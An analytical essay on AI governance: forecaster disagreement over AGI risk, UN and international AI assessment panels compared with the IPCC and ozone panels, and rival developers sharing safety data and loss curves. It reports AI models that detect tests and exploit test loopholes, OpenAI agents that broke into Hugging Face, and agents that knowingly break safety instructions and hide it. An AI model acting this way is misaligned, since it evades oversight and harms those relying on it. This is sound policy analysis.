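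That holds for precautions with small downsides, but much less for those with large ones. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of a catastrophe fatal to all eight billion people by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect the delay to save 160 million lives. Someone who puts it at 0.12% would expect it to save about one million, fewer than the six million people who would die because of the delay if AGI could prevent one death in ten. These two people could both sign a statement in favour of testing, then disagree about whether to delay the first model that failed a test.

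### Why argument changes so few minds

Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same assumptions and each one's conclusion is common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the requirement of identical starting assumptions is especially doubtful in practice.

Different starting points matter a great deal when one of them is close to zero. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will prove catastrophic as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 0.5% and the worried person to 62.5%. They have interpreted the evidence identically, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 points to 62. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, that ratio would have to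 be 333 instead of five.

The two groups in the 2023 project also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought such arguments usually have a faulty step and wanted real examples. Both groups put the chance of a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%. Such a solution would lower the worried group's median estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

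Unclear terms made the disagreements harder to resolve. A worried participant, summarising the sceptics' case, conceded that the arguments rely on vague concepts such as "intelligence". Another found one question about AI's goals almost meaningless because the answer depended on who would judge whether a model had met the definition. Some sceptics admitted that technical questions were far outside their field, so they had little basis for choosing between the two sides' experts other than whose style of reasoning they trusted.

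Loyalty may also have played a part. One participant in the 2022 tournament wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would be around to embarrass them if they were wrong about 2100. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence concerns only the worried side, but the sceptics, whose forecasts of AI progress turned out to be less accurate, could have been protecting their opinions too.

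### Formats that make disagreement useful

Morris proposes stricter rules for future debates. Each side would have to restate the other's argument to the other's satisfaction before answering it, and both would agree in advance which near-term events would change their minds. The 2023 project tried versions of both rules. Restating arguments ruled out misunderstanding as the main cause of the dispute but did not end it. Naming the evidence in advance at least gave participants something to check by 2030.

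Scientists use similar methods, called adversarial collaboration, to settle disputes between theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had tried it, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory held. But *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which draws on a project on rival theories of consciousness, warns that the need for a test on which both sides make a prediction can push researchers towards side issues. The AI debaters also ran into this problem. Questions about economic growth were easy to score, but participants split almost evenly on whether explosive growth would be a good or a bad sign.

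Some formats can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. The median of the tournament's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, so an organiser can get a better estimate by combining opinions than by pushing for consensus. Morris also suggests asking how likely a disaster would be under different policies. Two people who disagree about the overall risk might still agree that outside audits would halve it.

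For a forum on AGI, the most promising use of cruxes is to agree in advance on what developers will do if a particular test goes badly. Sceptics should find such a promise easy to accept. Suppose developers agree to delay for six months if testers find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The median sceptic in 2023 put the chance of that finding by 2030 at 1%, and so would expect less than two days of delay on average. The median worried participant put it at 25% and would expect about six and a half weeks, but would also think the delay far more valuable.

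The wording would have to be precise. One sceptic objected that a model might have all three abilities "in a very weak" form, and a company facing a costly delay would have an incentive to say the same. The choice of judge matters just as much, since most of the sceptics would have ignored alignment researchers who changed their minds. Before the results are known, developers and their critics would need to agree on testers they both trust.

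## International panels that assess the evidence on AI

Ministers who make decisions about AI need others to weigh the evidence first, because they do not have time to do it themselves. In other fields, governments have appointed assessment panels, groups of experts who summarise the evidence for them, usually without recommending policy. Three international groups published assessments of this kind on AI in 2026. The best-known earlier panels, on climate change and the ozone layer, have had very different results.

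### How an assessment panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has the most elaborate procedure. Its 195 member governments agree on what a report will cover and nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors. The authors are unpaid and review published research instead of doing new research for the panel. Other experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments.

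The IPCC expresses its certainty in fixed terms, so readers can see how the evidence has grown. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it judged this very likely. By 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

At the end, governments go through the summary line by line and approve it by consensus, though the authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. A government that has approved every sentence can hardly dismiss the report afterwards. But the procedure is slow, and a few determined objectors can weaken the text. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Oweke,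 who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks every such panel has to strike a balance, because scientists lose credibility if governments control them, but governments may ignore scientists who work in complete isolation.

### The ozone panels

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. CFCs were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and chemists had warned since 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet established its cause when governments signed the treaty.

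The negotiators expected to know more later, so they wrote regular reviews into the treaty. Its members must reconsider the limits at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Today separate panels cover the atmosphere, effects on health and the environment, and technology and costs. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind all of them without further ratification.

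The Montreal Protocol's first panels reported in 1989. The next year the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The panel on technology mattered as much as the one on the atmosphere. Many of its engineers came from companies that used CFCs and knew from experience which substitutes worked, so a manufacturer could not easily persuade governments that no substitutes existed.

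Scientists can also check compliance without anyone's permission, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018 American researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty originally targeted, and the scientific panel expects the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

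### Why the climate panel changed less

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the IPCC's first report in 1990. Its scientists were as rigorous as the ozone panels, but there were fewer binding limits to tighten in response to their findings. The 1992 climate treaty set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for rich countries, but the United States never joined, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own target. When the IPCC reports that the danger is greater than it thought, governments still have to decide whether to tighten any limits.

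The design of the treaties is only part of the explanation. CFCs were a small business, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of them, could hope to sell the substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Emissions might also have risen faster without the IPCC. In 2018 it reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Britain already had a climate law and an official committee whose advice the government had to respond to. The government asked the committee what the findings meant, and Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal target within nine months of the report.

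A panel is therefore most likely to change conduct where someone already has a duty to consider its findings and the power to change a rule. AGI has few producers, as CFCs did, but it resembles fossil fuels in how much money depends on it. Even an AI panel as well placed as the ozone panels would probably find it easier to tighten a test or safeguard than to slow the industry's main business.

### Three assessments of AI

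The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Britain commissioned it and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered.

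The UN General Assembly gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) a wider remit, which covers AI's opportunities, risks and social effects but not its military uses. The panel's 40 members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, lead the panel. They will present a full report in May 2027 at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others.

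The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists what researchers should study rather than assessing everything known. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it.

| | Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Over 30 writers under a chair | 40 members with three-year terms | Writers under a steering committee |
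| Role of governments | Nominees give technical feedback | General Assembly appoints members but does not approve the text | A Singaporean agency helps to steer and write |
| Role of companies | Reviewers at 18 companies | Four members work at big American technology firms | Employees of American and Chinese developers contribute |
| Policy advice | None | None | None, but research priorities sorted by policy area |

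### What they found

According to all three accounts, testing has fallen behind AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report in the *Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most such measures remained voluntary.

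The UN panel paid more attention to who controls AI and who benefits. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China 15%, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Access to a chatbot does not help much if it performs badly in the user's language. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved the sight of thousands because existing clinics could treat them.

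The Singapore group added a fourth research area, resilience, which is society's ability to withstand failures and misuse that nobody prevented. Its earlier three were assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The group added resilience partly because of the spread of models that anyone can download, which it estimates are only three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. It also wants tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI.

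The most useful finding for governments may be that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For instance, the group thinks the science of keeping child abuse imagery out of training data and detecting it is fairly mature, but that common standards and adoption are lacking. It concedes that better research alone will not help if developers have no incentive to use it.

The three share people and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chairs the *Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee in Singapore. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the *Safety Report*. The UN panel also cites the report for several of its own central claims.

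### Saying how sure they are

None of the groups can easily copy the IPCC's likelihood scale. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records, but there are no earlier AGIs to test forecasts against. The summary of the *Safety Report* calls it "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. This is honest, but officials cannot tell from it which outcome to prepare for. To make the range more concrete, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD.

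The UN panel lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, including how AI will affect employment, how much it helps terrorists make biological weapons, and whether existing rules work. It describes its report as a broad consensus and does not expect every member to endorse every point. This prevents one dissenter from causing deadlock, but readers cannot tell which points the members disputed. Specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on the risk of extinction after months of argument, so a panel would probably serve governments better by publishing both figures with the reasons for each than by seeking wording everyone could accept.

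### Independence from governments and companies

All three groups try to keep their authors free of pressure, though in different ways. For the *Safety Report*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, according to Bengio and colleagues on Bengio's website. The advisers comment on a draft, as do outside reviewers from civil society and from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Company reviewers can correct errors about their own systems, but they can also press for gentler wording. The writing team decides what to change and is free to refuse such requests.

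The UN panel has the most formal rules. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so if appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members promise not to take instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and anyone who helps draft them is accountable to the panel on matters of substance.

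Money could still give outsiders some influence over the panel. Its secretariat relies on voluntary contributions and thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund, for their support. The list of donors is public, so critics can look for signs of favour. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that starts in September 2027, which gives members who want their work to continue some reason not to antagonise governments.

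The organisers in Singapore sought breadth more than independence. The steering committee includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own safety body, and an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Such a group would be a poor judge of whether those companies are safe, but it is well suited to listing research the companies could share without revealing commercial secrets.

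### Use by governments

Most of the visible government use of these reports is publicity. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the *Safety Report*. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* summarises it for the public and names the country's adviser. The UN panel's preliminary report went to every government in the week before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva.

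The first edition of the *Safety Report*, from January 2025, had a clearer effect on law. An expert group advising California's governor drew on it in a report that June. In September the state enacted SB 53, which refers to the group's recommendations and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The *Safety Report* was one source among many, and California had been debating such a law since 2024. Still, its evidence reached official advisers while a legislature was considering a bill, much as the IPCC's findings did in Britain.

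### Yearly reports on a field that changes monthly

The *Safety Report* of February 2026 covers research published before December 2025. If the next edition appears a year later, officials will be relying on evidence at least 14 months old by then. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, an estimate that was accurate in December 2025 would be four to eleven times too low by February 2027. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Three months later, Anthropic's Mythos could complete tasks about six times as long.

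Their judgement on loss of control also proved a poor guide to what followed. They defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and wrote that current systems lacked the abilities this would require. The break-in at Hugging Face happened that summer. People did stop OpenAI's agents, so the judgement may still hold under that definition, but a minister who relied on it would have been poorly prepared for the break-in.

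Both groups have responded by publishing between editions. The *Safety Report* had two shorter updates in late 2025, the second on how developers and governments manage risks. The UN panel's mandate allows it to publish thematic briefs whenever it sees a need, and its first appeared on September 21, 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: an AI with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

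The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a second brief, on how countries can build the skills to use AI, had followed by November.

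Oweke points out that thematic briefs, which come out faster than annual reports, go through less scientific scrutiny. The brief on the break-in was released unedited so that world leaders gathering in New York could have it. Giving up some scrutiny for speed seems sensible for an incident that had happened once and might happen again. It would be less sensible for questions such as AI's effect on wages, where early studies often conflict and a few months' delay does less harm.

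While governments were still negotiating the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a more regular reporting schedule in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would cover risks, economic and social effects, access to AI, and development. Each group would report and then update its findings six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. A central committee would combine the results every year. This would spread the work over 60 to 80 people in addition to the committee, whereas the panel has 40 members, who have other jobs and meet mostly online. The General Assembly allowed the panel to create working groups but did not require any.

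### Models that the panels cannot see

The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and gives it no right to inspect a company's models or question its staff. The *Safety Report* is also a review of published evidence. The UN panel says that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". It concludes that assurance of safety largely depends on the developers' goodwill.

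Panels may have the least outside research to summarise on the strongest and most dangerous models, because leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The developers set these thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them. Ozone scientists could detect secret CFC production from a monitoring station in another country, but training an AI model leaves no similar trace in the air.

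Morse and colleagues proposed that the panel keep a standing council of advisers from large and small AI companies and a similar council from civil society. They wanted the company council to meet the panel's experts at least three times a year, and expected companies to share more in regular meetings than in response to occasional requests. Up to three experts with ties to industry could also join each working group, but none could join the committee that writes the main report.

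The technology panel on ozone shows that industry experts can be valuable, but its engineers often came from companies that bought CFCs and could manage without them. The closest equivalents in AI would be banks, hospitals and software firms that use the models and would suffer if the models failed. They could describe failures that a developer might prefer to keep quiet, but not what an unreleased model can do. Developers on an advisory council would still decide how much to disclose. Outside evaluators who already work inside the companies would be a better source, provided that their contracts let them speak to the panel.

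### Who picks the experts

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 without a vote, but the choice of members was contentious. More than 2,600 people applied. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of 40. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

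The American delegate called the selection "nontransparent" and, the Inquirer reported, told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel has no authority over anyone, so the objection about authority applies better to what might follow from its reports. But American distrust matters whether or not it is fair, because most frontier developers are American. The United States also declined to support the 2026 *Safety Report* after backing the first edition.

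The limit of two members per nationality adds to the difficulty. The United States and China produce almost all the leading models but have only four of the 40 seats between them. The limit makes sense for a panel whose subject includes people in countries without AI companies, but it leaves fewer seats for specialists in the newest systems. Some members do work outside their own countries, and Oweke counts four who work at big American technology firms. Those four have knowledge the panel needs, but they also have the conflict of interest that governments most wanted to avoid.

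In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, and leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will also overlook those people. The criticism applies less to the rest of the report, where the panel notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

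Governments disagreed about how much say they should have after the appointments. Developing countries wanted a modest link through which states could guide the panel's administration, and richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Morse and colleagues had proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 states would approve the annual report. The council would need a two-thirds majority (27 states) to change the experts' wording, but any state could add a dissenting footnote. This would have prevented a single government from holding up the text, as one can at the IPCC. The Assembly left states out of the process altogether, which helped the panel publish within four months of its first meeting but gave governments less reason to regard the findings as their own.

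### Nobody has to respond

Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when he presented the preliminary report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Bengio had made a similar appeal in February, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". Neither of them can compel anyone to act. The UN panel may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but member states need not reply, and developers have no duty to answer its findings.

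At the AI summit in Delhi in February, Bengio suggested adding a step between assessing the science and deciding on policy, in which scientists would set out possible policies and the likely consequences of each without choosing among them (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). This would help officials who accept that a risk is real but don't know what to do about it. But the IPCC has long compared climate policies this way, so setting out the options is evidently not enough when they are expensive.

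The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the ozone arrangement. It provides for a panel of independent experts who can send the European Commission a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and order the developer to reduce the risk. It can also adjust the computing-power threshold above which a model faces the strictest duties, without a new law. These powers apply to models on the European market, so they could fail to cover a system that an American company uses only internally, for instance to automate its own research.

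## How rival companies share safety information

An assessment panel can summarise only what others have disclosed, and developers keep much of what they know about their models private. They sometimes share this information with a competitor, either because a warning protects both companies or because each has something the other wants. How much they share depends mostly on how the competitor could use it.

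### What a company loses by sharing

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules, and one that works on one company's model often works on others. A company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak reveals almost nothing about how it trains its models, and it may get more than it gives. If six companies each find ten jailbreaks a year that the others don't know about, a company that shares its ten can receive fifty in return. Sharing test methods also gives away little, since a test for dangerous knowledge of biology does not reveal how to build a better model.

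Companies have more to lose from sharing incidents than from sharing other safety information. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other developers could check their own agents for the same behaviour, but OpenAI's customers, regulators and potential opponents in court also learned that it had lost control of a system. Sharing incidents confidentially removes part of that risk.

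Companies guard information about their progress most closely. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones rested on missing evidence, but readers had to take its word for those. This secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, and it may also benefit everyone else, because a leaked training shortcut speeds up the whole race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merely knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger.

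### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In June, its executive director described it to Congress as an "industry-supported non-profit" (Meserole, 2026), so the companies that share information through it also fund it. Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

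All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum distinguishes it from incident reporting, in which a company typically has to inform an authority within a fixed time and the information flows only one way.

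In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data on requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. The update says the exchanges supported the firms' safety work, but it gives no numbers and no example of a repaired model or a delayed release. The full agreement is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings the members have exchanged, or whether one member receives the others' jailbreaks without contributing any.

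In the best-known exchange since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods in April 2026 for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, calls this an escalation. Detecting copies can protect the public, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the three companies' revenue, so their cooperation here is poor evidence that they would share information that helped only the public.

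The Forum could answer some of these doubts by publishing how many warnings each member sent and how long the recipients took to fix the problem, without describing any jailbreaks. Instead, it plans to extend the sharing to non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This extension matters more for safety if SpaceXAI is one of them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

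The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. It also reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude Opus 4 on most of its measures.

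An exchange like this can reveal problems that a company's own testers have stopped noticing. This one came too late to affect a release because the models were already on sale. It also depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

A year later, in September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) mentions no second round of mutual tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since turned to embedded evaluators, who can examine models before release and have no competing product to sell.

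### OpenAI publishes its rate of progress

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers normally keep these figures secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

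Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity and measures it on a sample of its own code. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

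Even an improvement that small seems to matter a lot. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that produced OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

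Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five to six months, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old rate.

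The new rate may not last. A commenter called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the jump came from a backlog of earlier research. Broader indices of model capabilities also show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explains this mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss does not capture. Still, nobody outside OpenAI could have debated these explanations before the company released the figures.

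### What to measure, and when to slow down

Pachocki wanted the figures to lead to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not say what that first limit should be.

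Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind", and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he doubted that loss was a good basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Figures for four OpenAI models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Anthropic's post, show how much that stage can matter:

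| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by loss, GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four models, but o3 is much more capable. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to invent better training methods.

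Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He compared 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models regardless of loss. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would work harder on everything the cap did not cover.

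Comparing loss per token between companies raises a different problem. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The second model's average loss per token is then a fifth lower, so it would reach a common limit sooner without being any better. Dividing by the number of characters instead easily corrects this. For now, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the companies' loss curves fall but not how high they are.

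Cheating is harder to correct. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that companies under a perplexity limit would accumulate unused discoveries, which could be stolen or applied all at once when the limit ended. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard in force is easier to improve than one that does not exist.

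Anthropic would rather combine several measures: a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its earlier post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but two companies could count "research done by AI" very differently, and a neutral tester can recalculate loss much more easily than work out who did the research. It is probably sensible to use both, with loss as a rough check on whether a company's harder-to-verify figures are plausible.

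The exchange did make information public. In early November, Anthropic was still removing evidence from METR's report to keep it from competitors, but twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published one too. Between the two releases, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had called on Anthropic and Google to do so. But disclosing how fast a company is progressing does not commit it to slowing down.

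### What competition law allows

Competition law worries developers' lawyers because a good motive may not excuse an agreement. In the United States, courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their benefits, and judge most others by their effect on competition. The table gives a rough guide to how American law would treat different kinds of cooperation over AI.

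| What rival companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks, flaws or attackers | Low |
| Write common safety tests, with each company free to decide what to release | Low |
| Publish their own test results or measures of progress | Low if each company decides alone |
| Jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Very low, because the law protects petitions to government |
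| Privately exchange release dates, prices or research plans | High |
| Agree to delay a model or to cap its abilities | Highest, unless a law requires or exempts it |

Lehane's view that OpenAI needs no antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google is compatible with Amodei's legal worries about coordination, because the legal risk depends on what the companies coordinate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. An agreement to slow development would carry much more legal risk.

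Car makers have faced antitrust cases over similar agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. Those agreements made products worse for the public, whereas AI developers could argue that they were trying to prevent a disaster. But American courts may refuse to consider that defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the argument for an AI slowdown is very close to that one.

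Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt "individually", and a company that limits itself without any agreement faces much less legal risk. But the proposal also refers to common limits to which developers are committed. If a court found an understanding behind several companies' identical limits, it would not matter that each company had announced its own.

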